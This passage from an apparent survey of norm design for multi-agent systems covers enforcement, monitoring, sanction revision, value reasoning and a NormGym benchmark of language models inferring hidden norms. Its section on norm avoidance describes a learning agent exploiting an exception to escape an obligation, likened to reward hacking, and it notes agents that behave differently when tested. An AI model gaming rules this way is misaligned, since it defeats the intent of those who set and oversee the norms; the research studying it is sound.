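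In NOVA, the agents vote to pick one system from the set. Each agent chooses one norm parameter at random as its priority, gives it a weight of 0.8, and divides the remaining 0.2 among the others. It then votes for the system with the highest weighted total, and the system with the most votes wins.

This vote barely reflects the agents' values, because each agent votes according to a randomly chosen parameter and nothing in the procedure makes it favour its own group's value. Taken literally, the procedure would have an agent whose priority is taxation vote for the system that taxes its group the most. In the five-value test, the winning system taxed the poorest group at 70.5%, although that group wanted only a low tax rate. A vote on the outcomes for each value would test the idea better.

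Riad and colleagues report better results than Montes and Sierra, even though NOVA optimizes for equality and fairness at once. One of its two-value solutions scores 0.86 on equality and 0.80 on fairness. This solution would dominate the compatibility system but not the system designed for fairness, which scores higher on fairness.

The comparison is also doubtful because NOVA's solution violates the model's constraints. Its probability of detection is 91.7%, although the limit is 50%, and its shares of the fund add up to 276% instead of 100%. The program may rescale the shares before using them, but that would not explain the detection rate. It is easier to make evaders poor when nine out of ten get caught in every round, so the higher scores do not show that the search itself is better.

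All these searches happen before the norms take effect. An earlier proposal by Riad and Golpayegani, described in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, instead creates norms while the system runs. It looks for similar past cases and uses a utility function that combines the objectives of the system and the agents. This method can respond to changes in the society, but combining the objectives in one function again hides the trade-offs between them.

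### From toy societies to real policies

Behaviour in the tax society is fixed, since evaders keep evading even under norms where they are caught almost every second round. *Can Poverty Be Reduced by Acting on Discrimination?* (Aguilera, Montes and colleagues, 2024) simulates agents that make more of their own decisions. The agents represent residents of Barcelona, with profiles based on real demographic data. Each agent has needs such as food, shelter, financial security and friendship, which become more urgent over time. It weights each need by urgency and importance, then chooses the action it expects to satisfy its needs best.

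The norms represent policies that were in force or under discussion in parliament. They include a monthly payment of 735 to people with no wealth, housing for homeless people, and a fine for sleeping in the street. With help from specialised charities, Aguilera and colleagues classified the policies by whether they discriminated against the poor. In the simulation, discrimination was associated with higher wealth inequality.

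Part of this result follows directly from the norms. A payment to people with nothing reduces inequality, and a fine on people who sleep in the street increases it, even if nobody changes their behaviour. A simulation is more useful for effects that can't be calculated from the norms alone, such as whether people with a secure home find work, but its predictions of these effects depend heavily on the model's assumptions. Aguilera and colleagues set the numbers that govern behaviour partly by running trials and checking whether wealth and daily activities looked reasonable. They also note that inequality of wealth measures only one aspect of poverty.

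More recent simulations use language models both to play the citizens and to design the rules. In *LLM Economist* (2025), one model, the planner, proposes income tax rates, starting from the current US schedule. Workers, also played by language models, adapt to the rates for a simulated tax year, and then the planner revises the rates. The planner's rates produced about the same social welfare as the optimal rates calculated with the economist Emmanuel Saez's method.

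*TaxAgent* (2025) describes another planner of this kind. It achieved the best social outcome of four tax systems, including the one based on Saez's method, and increased equality with little loss of productivity. Saez's method relies on assumptions about how people respond to taxes, so a planner may outperform it only because the simulated citizens respond differently. The comparison doesn't show whether real citizens would respond as the simulated ones do.

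This problem is smaller when the society consists of artificial agents. A regulator setting norms for delivery robots or trading programs can run the same software in a simulation if their makers cooperate. It could then watch how hurried agents respond to an obligation to clean up garbage instead of guessing. The simulation would still be unreliable if the agents behaved differently when tested, or if new agents joined later.

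Even with a good simulation, the regulator needs formulas that express its values. In *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) write that the field still lacks metrics for how much norms promote or demote values and how this changes over time. They also want metrics that distinguish agents who comply because they accept a norm from those who only fear punishment. The final state of a simulation can look the same in both cases, although a society that complies only out of fear may collapse once enforcement weakens.

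Ajmeri and colleagues recommend that regulators keep measuring alignment after a norm takes effect and use the results to search for revisions. Signs of trouble would include repeated violations, open challenges to a norm and falling trust in institutions. A pattern of violations, more than a single one, may show that a norm no longer fits the values of the agents it governs. They note that existing methods for revising norms often respond only to whether agents comply and whether the norms are effective. Such a method might respond to widespread kicking by raising the fine, when residents are kicking because they have come to care more about arriving on time.

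## Monitoring, sanctions and rules that cannot be broken

A norm changes conduct only if something leads agents to follow it. The regulator can make violations impossible, which is called regimentation, or it can leave agents able to break the norm and punish those who do, which is called enforcement. *Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2019) gives the example of a road that cars should stay off. Closing the road regiments the norm, while fining the cars that use it enforces it.

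### Making violations impossible

Electronic institutions are software platforms on which agents trade or negotiate under fixed rules, much as people do in an auction house. Agents affect each other only by sending messages, and the platform checks every message before passing it on. If an agent bids after the bidding has closed, the platform discards the bid. This works whatever the agent's goals or internal design, because every message must go through the platform. But the platform cannot prevent violations that happen elsewhere. A winning bidder may fail to pay from an outside account, and the institution then needs a sanction, such as keeping a deposit.

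Other platforms regiment norms through the tools that agents use. *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (Kampik, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) describes JaCaMo, on which developers program agents together with their environment and organisation. Agents in such systems act on shared tools and resources through the operations these offer, so a designer can leave out an operation or attach a condition to it. In the paper's example of a vaccination centre, an automated cold store releases vaccines only to authorised staff. The staff should use the doses before they spoil, but the cold store cannot make them. A company that runs agents built on language models can likewise withhold the tool or password that an action requires.

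Prohibitions are easier to regiment than obligations. In the public civility game, the regulator could have manufacturers remove delivery robots' ability to kick, but the robots would still not clean. To regiment Obl(cg), the obligation to clean up garbage in the way, the regulator would have to block every alternative, for example with a gate that opens only once the garbage is in the bin.

Regimentation requires control over the environment, which a regulator often lacks. Kampik and colleagues point out that nobody can centrally control all the agents on the Web, where activity also crosses legal jurisdictions. Even where regimentation is possible, it may restrict agents more than necessary. Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2022) argue this for open systems in *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems*. Criado also considers regimentation too rigid for many domains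 in *A Practical Resource-Constrained Norm Monitor*.

The rigidity matters most when an agent has a good reason to break the norm. The gate would hold up a robot carrying urgent medicine just as long as one carrying a pizza. The regulator could write an exception for medicine into the norm, but only if it foresaw the need. Under enforcement, the robot could break the norm and pay the fine, or the regulator could waive the fine afterwards. Regimentation also leaves no violations for a program like IRON to learn from.

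### From an active norm to a sanction

To enforce a norm, a regulator needs more than a precondition and an action. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2014), in *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors*, write a norm as a condition, an obligation or prohibition, a deadline and a sanction. For Obl(cg), the deadline could be the moment the agent leaves the street, and the sanction could be a fine. Enforcement then goes through five steps:

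1. The norm becomes active when its condition holds, here when an agent finds garbage in front of it.
2. A monitor observes what the agent does.
3. The monitor establishes whether the agent has complied. An agent violates an obligation if it reaches the deadline without having done what the norm requires. It violates a prohibition if it does what the norm forbids before the deadline.
4. If the agent has violated the norm, the sanction follows.
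5. The norm expires for that occasion, and becomes active again the next time its condition holds.

An active norm stays active even if its condition stops holding, so an agent can't escape the obligation by stepping around the garbage. The obligation also needs a deadline, because without one an agent could put off cleaning forever and never violate the norm. A prohibition without a deadline would stay active until the agent broke it.

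The monitor's task is simple if it can observe everything relevant. It goes through the agent's states once and needs to store only whether the norm is active. Some models add further parts to the norm; *Towards an Adaptive and Normative Multi-Agent System Metamodel and Language* (Viana, Lucena and Alencar, 2021), for example, includes rewards for compliance as well as punishments for violations.

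### When a self-interested agent complies

Suppose an agent gains g by violating a norm, the regulator detects violations with probability p, and the sanction costs the agent s. On average, the agent then gains g − p · s from a violation. If it cares only about this average, it complies when

p · s > g.

A reward r for compliance would add r to the left side. The condition assumes that the agent knows the chance of detection and is indifferent to risk.

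The numbers in this example are invented. Ten agents, all subject to Obl(cg), each find a piece of garbage in their way. Kicking it aside takes no time. Cleaning it up takes the first agent 1 minute, the second 2 minutes and so on up to 10 minutes, because some agents are further from a bin than others. Every agent considers paying the fine as bad as losing 15 minutes.

As before, civility is 1 minus twice the share of garbage left in the street. Timeliness is 1 minus twice the ratio of the time lost to the 55 minutes that the agents would lose if they all cleaned.

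| Chance of detection | Expected fine, in minutes | Agents who clean | Civility | Timeliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | -1 | 1 |
| 10% | 1.5 | 1 | -0.8 | 0.96 |
| 30% | 4.5 | 4 | -0.2 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 7.5 | 7 | 0.4 | -0.02 |
| 70% | 10.5 | 10 | 1 | -1 |

The norm is the same in every row, but it produces a mostly timely society when detection is weak and a civil one when detection is strong. With no detection, the agents behave as they would if kicking were permitted.

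Enforcement can therefore provide a compromise that none of the candidate norms offers. If the regulator adds the two scores with equal weights, 30% detection is the best of the five levels, with a total of 0.44. If civility counts double, 70% is best. Partial enforcement does well with equal weights because the agents who comply are the ones who lose the least time by cleaning.

A regulator could also raise the fine instead of the chance of detection. A fine worth 45 minutes with a 10% chance of detection has the same expected penalty as one worth 15 minutes with a 30% chance, and it requires less monitoring. But a wrongly imposed fine would do three times as much harm, and an agent that cannot pay the full 45 minutes would be deterred less than the formula implies.

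How well a fine deters violations depends on the mix of agents. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, in *Runtime Revision of Sanctions in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, simulate cars that differ in how they like to drive and how much they will pay to do so. Every violation is detected, so a car breaks a speed limit only if it is willing to pay the full fine. With four types of car in equal numbers, the maximum share of violators is 100% with no fine, 50% with a fine of 1, 25% with a fine of 2 and zero with a fine of 3. If three quarters of the cars are of the type that likes speed and is most willing to pay, up to 75% still break the limit with a fine of 2.

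These are upper limits, because a car that prefers to speed may be unable to in heavy traffic. Traffic can also force a car to break a norm. Dell'Anna and colleagues give the example of a minimum speed on a crowded road, where cars may have to drive below it. A higher fine would only punish them more for something they cannot avoid.

### What monitors cannot see

Alechina and colleagues study monitors that cannot always tell whether an agent has complied. In their main example, the speed limit on part of a ring road is 60 mph, and cars can travel only at 60, 70 or 80. The camera can detect only whether a car is going faster than 70, so it can catch a car at 80 but cannot distinguish a lawful car at 60 from an unlawful one at 70.

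The regulator could buy a better camera, or it could change the norm to one that the camera can check. Alechina and colleagues provide a method for changing the norm so that agents are never punished for conduct the original norm allowed. In the example, the new norm forbids only speeds above 70.

The method lists every combination of observations that the monitor could make. It then rewrites each part of the norm in terms of these combinations, giving the agent the benefit of the doubt:

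| Part of the norm | In an obligation | In a prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | It certainly holds | It certainly holds |
| Required or forbidden state | The agent may have reached the required state | The agent has certainly reached the forbidden state |
| Deadline | It has certainly passed | It may have passed |

Alechina and colleagues prove that no other norm that the monitor can fully check catches more violations than the resulting norm without also punishing compliant agents. The method can be slow, because the number of combinations may double with each additional yes-or-no observation.

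This method can change which value the regulator promotes with the garbage norms. Suppose a street camera shows what lies in front of an agent and whether the agent cleans it up, but not what else the agent sees. If garbage is anywhere else, the regulator can't be certain that the agent sees it, so the method narrows the wide obligation, Obl(ca), to Obl(cg), which covers only garbage right in front of the agent. The regulator chose the most civil norm but can enforce only the compromise. It would do better to replace each candidate norm with its enforceable version before scoring them.

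Avoiding unfair punishment also makes sanctions more effective. If the regulator wrongly fines compliant agents with probability q, they lose q · s on average, so an agent has reason to comply only if (p − q) · s > g. In the ten-agent illustration, 50% detection leads seven agents to clean. If the regulator also fined 20% of those who cleaned, only four would still have reason to do so. However, this method would be the wrong choice where a missed violation could kill someone, because a regulator may then prefer to stop some innocent agents.

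Another solution is better monitoring. *Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout) analyses different types of monitors. But monitoring costs money, and *Resource-Bounded Norm Monitoring in Multi-agent Systems* (Criado, 2018) points out that much of the research ignores this. Criado's earlier monitor chooses which resources to deploy by comparing their cost with their value for detecting violations.

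That value can be zero even when detection improves. For the ten agents, raising the chance of detection from 30% to 33% would increase the expected fine from 4.5 to 4.95 minutes. The fifth agent loses 5 minutes by cleaning, so it would still kick the garbage aside, and no other agent would change its behaviour either.

### Changing sanctions while the system runs

A regulator rarely knows in advance which fine will work. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz's *Runtime Norm Revision using Bayesian Networks* describes a program that revises norms when their enforcement appears ineffective. The 2019 paper applies the same idea to the sanction for a single norm.

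Its test is a simulated ring road with a speed limit, where the city wants short journeys and few halted cars. Traffic can be light or heavy, with or without an obstacle on the road, which makes four situations. The fine in each situation can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, so there are 4⁴ = 256 possible combinations of fines.

The program records whether cars obey the limit and whether the city achieves its objectives. From these records it trains a Bayesian network, a model of how the probability of one event depends on others. If the probability of success falls below a target t, the program changes the fine. One strategy, called synergy, decides only whether there should be more violations or fewer. The other, called sensitivity, also estimates how large the change should be. It looks for a change Δ in the violation rate that satisfies

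P(success) + [P(success | violated) − P(success | obeyed)] · Δ ≥ t.

Suppose the city succeeds 90% of the time when cars obey the limit and 30% of the time when they violate it. With a violation rate of 50%, it succeeds 60% of the time. To reach 80%, the violation rate has to fall by 0.2/0.6, or about 33 percentage points, to 17%. The program then chooses a fine that should bring the rate close to this level, based on its estimate of what drivers are willing to pay.

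On average, sensitivity found a good setting in 5 steps and synergy in 15. The difference was largest in a scenario with a speed limit of only 3 metres per second and mostly cautious drivers, where sensitivity took an average of 14 steps and synergy took 50. All ten good settings in that scenario involved some speeding. In light traffic with an obstacle, for instance, the violation rate had to be between 9% and 17%. Stricter enforcement would have made the traffic worse, although a more sensible speed limit might have removed the need for violations.

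The later paper extends the method to two norms, a speed limit and a minimum distance between cars. Changing the fine for one norm can affect compliance with the other, because a car that keeps its distance may also have to slow down. Dell'Anna and colleagues tested six strategies in 12 experiments, each with 256 possible settings. The table compares two of these strategies with a random search. The first determines only the direction of each change, while the second calculates the size of the changes for both norms together.

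| Good settings out of 256 | Random search (calculated) | Direction only | Direction and size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 84 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 36 | 5.5 | 12 |
| 4 | 50 | 33 | 8 |
| 3 | 63 | 21 | 12 |

The numbers are the average number of revisions the program makes before it finds a good setting. The strategy that calculates the size of changes was the most reliable, averaging fewer than 13 revisions in every experiment. But when good settings are common, it has little or no advantage over guessing.

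The paper greatly overstates how many settings a random search would have to try. It gives an average of 98.8% for the hardest experiment, but that is the share of settings that fail. If k of the 256 settings work, a random search tries (256 − k)/(k + 1) failing ones on average before it finds one that works. For k = 3 this is about 63, or 25% of the total. The best strategy still needs only about a fifth as many attempts as random search.

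These results depend on perfect monitoring and on an accurate estimate of what each type of driver will pay. The drivers' preferences also stay the same. Dell'Anna and colleagues acknowledge that if preferences changed, the program would have to re-evaluate what it had learned, because a fine that failed with one group of drivers might work with another.

### Changing the norm itself

Sometimes no fine works, because the norm prohibits the wrong thing. The 2022 paper by Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues therefore presents DDNR (Data-Driven Norm Revision), a program that revises the norm itself. It works on prohibitions with a condition and a deadline. One example forbids a vehicle that enters the second kilometre of a motorway from exceeding 70 km/h until it reaches the seventh.

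DDNR starts from records of individual journeys, which a person or another program has labelled as good or bad for the system's objectives. In the experiments, the labels depended on travel time and carbon dioxide emissions. A norm is wrong about a journey if it prohibits a good one or allows a bad one. DDNR generates variations of the original norm and selects those that are wrong about fewer journeys. In a traffic simulation, the revised norms were significantly more accurate than the original ones.

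Unlike the programs that adjust fines, DDNR works without information about what drivers want. But it uses records of journeys that drivers made under the old norm, and they may drive differently under the new one. If cars slow down for the restricted stretch and then speed up to make up time, emissions could rise elsewhere. The regulator would have to collect new records after each revision to find out.

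Both kinds of program, like the search for tax norms, serve only the objectives that the regulator measures. If a city measured how quickly agents arrive but not how clean the streets are, a program that adjusts fines could lower the fines until nobody cleaned, and DDNR could end up prohibiting agents from stopping to clean.

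## How agents respond to the norms they are given

An agent that weighs the expected sanction against its gain from a violation has to know the norm and do the calculation. Some agents have no notion of norms at all, and others consider more than the sanction. Kampik and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agent:

- **Norm-unaware agents** do not represent norms, so only outside measures such as regimentation can make them comply.
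- **Norm-aware agents** recognise norms and choose whether to follow them. Their choice depends on how well the norm fits their goals, how large the penalty is and how likely the regulator is to enforce it.
- **Value-aware agents** can also reason about the values behind a norm, which lets them take part in creating and revising norms.

### One norm, three robots

Suppose three delivery robots find garbage in their way. They are subject to Obl(cg), the obligation to clean it up, and the expected fine for a violation is worth 7.5 minutes.

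The norm-unaware robot kicks the garbage aside however large the fine, because its program doesn't connect the fine with kicking. Its maker could program it to clean up the garbage, and it would then comply while remaining norm-unaware. But someone would have to reprogram it whenever the regulator revised the norm.

The norm-aware robot cleans if the trip to the bin takes 5 minutes and kicks if it takes 9. If the robot reads the norms from a shared source, it learns of a revision at once, though it may be halfway through a plan that no longer complies.

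The value-aware robot knows that the obligation serves civility. If it puts civility first, it will walk the 9 minutes to the bin even though the fine would cost less. If it is carrying urgent medicine, it may decide to break the norm, but it can still push the garbage against a wall, where the garbage blocks nobody.

Per(kg), the permission to kick, also affects the robots differently. The norm-unaware robot kicks with or without it. The norm-aware robot starts kicking if it is in a hurry, and the value-aware robot that puts civility first never uses the permission. The values a norm system promotes in practice therefore depend on the mix of agents. Scores based on judgement functions don't take this mix into account.

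### Why an agent should know what a norm is for

In *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017) argue that agents in open systems should be able to reason about values, because situations will arise that the norms' writers did not foresee. They use the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Suppose the city enforces the rule with bollards to protect people in the park. If someone there has a heart attack, the bollards keep the ambulance out, and the rule harms a person it should protect. A fine would let the ambulance through but still give its driver a reason to stay out.

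Bench-Capon and Modgil doubt that any list of exceptions can be complete. They follow the philosopher R. M. Hare, who saw moral principles as a store of conclusions from earlier reasoning. People usually apply these principles without much thought, but when a case doesn't fit, they think it through from the beginning and remember the answer. An agent can reason through such a case only if it knows which values the norm serves.

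In Bench-Capon and Modgil's model, the agent maps the possible states of its surroundings and the joint actions (the combinations of what all the agents do at the same moment) that lead from one state to another. It records whether each change of state promotes, demotes or does not affect each value. From these records it draws arguments such as "clean, because it promotes civility" and "don't clean, because it demotes timeliness".

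The two arguments attack each other, and an attack succeeds only if the attacking argument's value ranks at least as high as the other's. An agent that ranks civility first therefore cleans, and one that ranks timeliness first does not, although they agree on all the facts. When an action affects several values, only the most preferred one counts. Like the simplest methods for choosing norms by rank, the model cannot represent differences in how much actions promote a value.

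### The road traffic example

Bench-Capon and Modgil apply the model to the British rule that drivers keep to the left, which serves progress and safety. In their example, there is a stationary obstacle in one car's lane while another car approaches in the opposite lane. Both cars could stop safely. Each car can continue, slow down, stop, change lane or mount the pavement, so there are 25 joint actions.

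The driver first considers obeying the rule. If the car continues or slows down, it hits the obstacle and loses both progress and safety. If it stops, it stays safe but makes no progress. Obeying therefore harms at least one of the values the rule serves, so the driver has a reason to consider breaking it.

The driver then compares the ways of breaking it. Mounting the pavement endangers an unknown number of pedestrians whatever the other car does. The result of changing lane depends on the oncoming car:

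| What the oncoming car does | Result if the driver changes lane |
|---|---|
| Continues or slows down | The cars collide head-on, and both lose progress and safety |
| Stops | The driver gets past, and the oncoming car loses progress |
| Changes lane | The oncoming car loses progress and safety |
| Mounts the pavement | Pedestrians may get hurt |

Finally, the driver predicts what the other car will do and chooses an action by ranking values. A driver who ranks safety above progress stops, because stopping keeps the car safe whatever the other car does. A driver who cares enough about progress to risk a collision changes lane and relies on the other car to stop. If no car is coming, changing lane threatens nobody, so it is better than waiting or mounting the pavement. Bench-Capon and Modgil expect most drivers to obey the rule when a car is coming and break it when the road is clear.

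An agent that knew only the rule could not tell whether changing lane or mounting the pavement is worse, because the rule forbids both without ranking them. The agent would also have to wait behind a parked car until somebody moved it.

The example also shows why it matters whose values an agent considers. For a driver who considers only their own progress and safety, changing lane turns out well under three of the oncoming car's five possible actions, but in all three someone else is made worse off or put at risk.

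Real traffic rules usually let drivers pass parked cars, so the regulator has already written this exception into the rules. Cases that have no exception yet are harder, and an agent's mistakes in them are also harder to foresee.

### When an agent's values differ from the regulator's

If agents may break norms for the sake of values, they can undo the regulator's choice. Suppose the regulator ranks civility above timeliness and enacts Obl(cg). An agent that ranks timeliness higher can kick the garbage aside, reasoning that cleaning would demote timeliness. If most agents reason this way, the street ends up as it would if kicking were permitted.

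Bench-Capon and Modgil argue that designers must give agents an order of values that is acceptable to the society in which they act. Several orders may be acceptable, because morality may settle only some comparisons between values. They suggest looking for an acceptable order in court decisions and in fables and parables. Court decisions often depend on which value the judge puts first, and programs can search for the order that best explains a set of cases. Fables and parables were written to recommend particular orders.

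Under a test from earlier work, moral agents do not put a less important value of their own above a more important value of someone else. A robot that risks hitting a pedestrian with garbage to save a minute would fail this test.

The two stories that Bench-Capon and Modgil use throughout their paper show how hard it is to extract a single order of values. In Aesop's fable, the ant works all summer while the grasshopper plays, and in winter the ant refuses to share its food. In the parable of the Prodigal Son, the father takes back a son who has wasted his inheritance. The ant ranks justice above the grasshopper's life, while the father ranks mercy above justice. A program that learned from only one of the stories would learn only that story's order. Bench-Capon and Modgil suggest a compromise that obliges agents to help the first time and forbids them to help again. They also note that the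 son in the parable repents.

A society's prevailing order may also be unjust. Bench-Capon and Modgil describe a feudal society that stays stable partly because the powerless learn to value deference. An agent that took its values from that society's courts and stories would learn to value deference too.

A further difficulty is that the regulator of an open system cannot make every designer install an acceptable order.

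A regulator could reduce the risk by excusing a violation only if it serves the norm's own values better than compliance would. This would excuse the ambulance in the park but not the hurried agent that kicks garbage. The regulator would have to publish the values behind each norm, and someone would have to judge the excuses afterwards. Kampik and colleagues mention a less risky option for agents with time to spare, which is to ask the regulator to change the norm by telling it what they want to do in a given situation.

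### Training agents to be civil

The agents in the original public civility game do not reason about values. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues make them civil through reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually learns the policy, or way of acting, that earns the most. In their 2020 paper, the reward has three parts:

R = R₀ + R_N + R_E

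R₀ is the agent's individual reward for reaching its destination. R_N subtracts a penalty whenever the agent violates a norm, here by throwing garbage at the other agent. R_E adds a reward for praiseworthy actions, here taking garbage to the bin. A policy is ethically aligned if it never incurs a penalty and earns as much reward for praiseworthy actions as possible. With Q-learning, a simple and widely used learning algorithm, both agents learned ethically aligned policies. These policies formed an equilibrium, so neither agent could have earned more by changing only its own policy.

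This works only if the ethical rewards are large enough. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (2021), calculate how large they have to be for a single learning agent. They multiply both ethical parts by a weight w, so that the agent maximises R₀ + w(R_N + R_E). Their algorithm has three steps:

1. Find the policies that are best for some positive value of w.
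2. Among these, pick out the ones with the highest ethical reward.
3. Calculate how large w must be for these to beat all the others.

The totals in the following example are invented, but they show how the calculation works.

| Policy | Individual reward | Penalty | Reward for praiseworthy actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw garbage at the other agent | 10 | -1 | 0 | 10 − w |
| Throw it aside safely | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
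| Take it to the bin | 6 | 0 | 1 | 6 + w |

If the weight w is below 1, the agent throws garbage at the other agent. Between 1 and 3, it throws the garbage aside, which complies with the norm but earns no praise. Above 3, it takes the garbage to the bin. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that a large enough weight exists whenever at least one policy achieves the best possible result on both ethical parts at once. There might be no such policy if, for example, the only way to the bin led through a forbidden area.

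The weights a regulator uses to choose norms can lead to a compromise between civility and timeliness. This algorithm instead searches for a weight at which the agent puts the ethical objective first, however long that takes. The agent saves time only when doing so doesn't make it less ethical. A regulator that wanted a compromise would have to use a lower weight or define civility less strictly.

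A norm applies to every agent in the street, while training rewards shape only the agents that learn from them, so a robot trained elsewhere will still kick. However, a simulation can detect every violation during training, which no street camera can do. The rewards can also encourage good actions that no norm requires. But the trained agent has no representation of the norm, so it has to be retrained if the regulator revises the norm.

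The proof applies only to agents that have found the best policy, so an agent that is still learning may be uncivil. The researchers who developed the method also designed the game, which is a small grid world. According to *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), environments for testing ethical agents often mirror the assumptions of the approaches they support. Success in the game is therefore weak evidence that agents would be civil on streets where civility is harder to define.

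### Exceptions and norm avoidance

A fixed penalty does not allow for exceptions. In the 2026 thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Benoît Alcaraz addresses this with π-NoCCHIO, a system that gives a learning agent a set of advisers. Each adviser represents a stakeholder, such as the user, the law or the manufacturer. The advisers argue about whether a norm applies in the current situation, and the agent learns from the outcome.

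One adviser may give a reason that defeats the norm, and another may give a reason that reinstates it. For instance, an urgent delivery could defeat a robot's obligation to clean, but the customer's absence until evening could reinstate it. Alcaraz tested the system on a simulated taxi that has to do its job while following the relevant norms.

Alcaraz objects to an earlier system that combined ethical judgements and task performance in a single reward, because the agent can then trade compliance with a norm for success in its task. π-NoCCHIO builds on an agent that prioritises compliance. The weight that Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues calculate has a similar effect because it is large enough to rule out such trades.

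The advisers need to know the exceptions, but writing them all by hand is a lot of work, so the thesis includes an algorithm, ARIA, that extracts them from records of behaviour. Bench-Capon and Modgil had rejected this kind of approach in 2017, because learning from data finds rules that many cases support and is poorly suited to finding exceptions. ARIA's task is narrower than the one they had in mind, since it starts from a known norm and looks only for the reasons that cancel or restore it. It still cannot learn an exception that never occurs in the records.

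Exceptions also let agents escape norms, which Alcaraz calls norm avoidance. If robots that carry medicine do not have to clean up garbage, a learning robot might discover that it saves time by always carrying a packet of aspirin. It never violates the norm, so it never incurs a penalty, but the street stays dirty. Alcaraz compares this to reward hacking, in which an agent earns its reward in a way the designer did not intend.

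Alcaraz doubts that writing norms more carefully would be enough to prevent avoidance, since serious design flaws have often gone unnoticed in the history of computing. Any remedy must also leave acceptable behaviour unblocked. This is difficult because a robot that carries medicine because a patient needs it meets the same condition as the robot with the aspirin. Alcaraz therefore compares remedies in test environments that differ in whether the agent or an outside event triggers the exception, and in whether the agent could have reached its goal while fully complying.

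### Learning norms by watching others

Agents that enter an unfamiliar community may find that nobody tells them its norms. Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built agents that infer norms from what others do. Each agent assumes that the others share a set of norms while pursuing their own interests. If they repeatedly act against those interests, a norm may be the reason. The agent updates its belief in each possible norm with Bayes' rule:

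P(norm | conduct) ∝ P(conduct | norm) · P(norm)

Suppose a newcomer to the civility game thinks there is a 10% chance that cleaning is obligatory. It expects hurried agents to clean 80% of the time if cleaning is obligatory and 10% of the time if not. After seeing one agent clean, it raises the probability of an obligation to 47%, and after seeing a second, to 88%. If it believed that the agents were tidy and would clean 70% of the time even without an obligation, the first observation would raise the probability only to 11%.

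In Oldenburg and Tan's simulation, agents pick apples, which grow more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Three experienced agents followed five norms, one of which obliged cleaners to clean the river once it was more than 30% polluted. A newcomer watched them to infer which of 68 possible norms they followed. After 300 steps it had found 83% of the real norms on average, whereas methods that learn habits from sanctions need millions of steps. However, only 32% of the norms it inferred were real.

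Some of the imaginary norms came from coincidences. For example, the newcomer concluded that agents may not move when the river is more than 55% dirty. It had never seen anyone do so, because the cleaners never let the river get that dirty. It also tended to miss one real norm, the farmers' duty to pay their cleaners. The farmers had to run after the cleaners to pay them, and when they failed, the newcomer often took this as evidence that they had no such duty.

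Obligations were also harder to pass on than prohibitions. In another experiment, new agents regularly replaced old ones. A prohibition on eating too many apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, but the agents collectively forgot their obligations even when each lived for 600. The obligations applied only to certain roles and situations, so newcomers rarely saw anyone fulfil them. For the same reason, an unwritten duty to clean up garbage could die out on a street where garbage is rare.

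### Hidden norms in NormGym

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) tested whether language models can infer a hidden norm. A newcomer enters a simulated place such as a café, where six to ten agents move around on a grid. It has its own task, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. The simulation doesn't prevent the newcomer from breaking the norm, but a red X appears for one step on any agent that does, so the newcomer can learn from others' mistakes as well as its own.

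The 50 norms are deliberately arbitrary, so that a model cannot simply recall them from its training. They fall into four groups:

- access norms, such as a ban on using a particular door
- procedure norms, such as a rhythm of moving and waiting
- coordination norms, such as queueing in a zigzag
- allocation norms, such as the order in which agents may take seats

The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm. It then enters test episodes, where it can no longer revise its belief about the norm. Half of these episodes use the same layout and half use a new one. The shortest route always breaks the norm, so an agent cannot succeed by ignoring it. The table shows how often each newcomer finished its task without violating the norm.

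| Newcomer | Same layout | New layout |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Best of four smaller language models | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| Best agent trained by reinforcement learning | 12.7% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Humans, best result for each norm | 88% | 88% |

The tasks themselves were easy for the strongest models. Claude Opus 5 achieved 95.7% of its goals in the same layout. When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its success rate more than doubled, so its main difficulty was working out what the norm was. A regulator could avoid most such failures by publishing its norms.

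The human result overstates how well a typical person does, because Li and colleagues report only the best performer on each norm. Fifty participants each tried two of 25 norms, so about four people attempted each one. The researchers included the human test mainly to check that the tasks were solvable.

The models learned mostly from their own violations. They learned less from seeing others punished and almost nothing from seeing others comply. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, wrongly believed that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It then saw 173 moves that broke this supposed rule go unpunished, but dropped this belief only after it was sanctioned itself. Most human participants reported relying on watching others, or equally on that and their own experience. A newcomer that learns like these models has to break a norm to discover it, which is acceptable for a norm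 about queuing but not for a safety rule.

Li and colleagues also trained a small model on some of the norms and tested it on other norms of the same kind. The best training method taught it both to choose permitted actions and to judge other agents' actions. This raised its success rate from 0% to 13.7%, but the model still learned almost nothing from other agents' behaviour.

NormGym is simpler than real communities, where norms change and people often express disapproval late, privately or not at all. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released newer models than those tested, so the scores may understate what the best agents can do.

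### When agents cheat despite a stated rule

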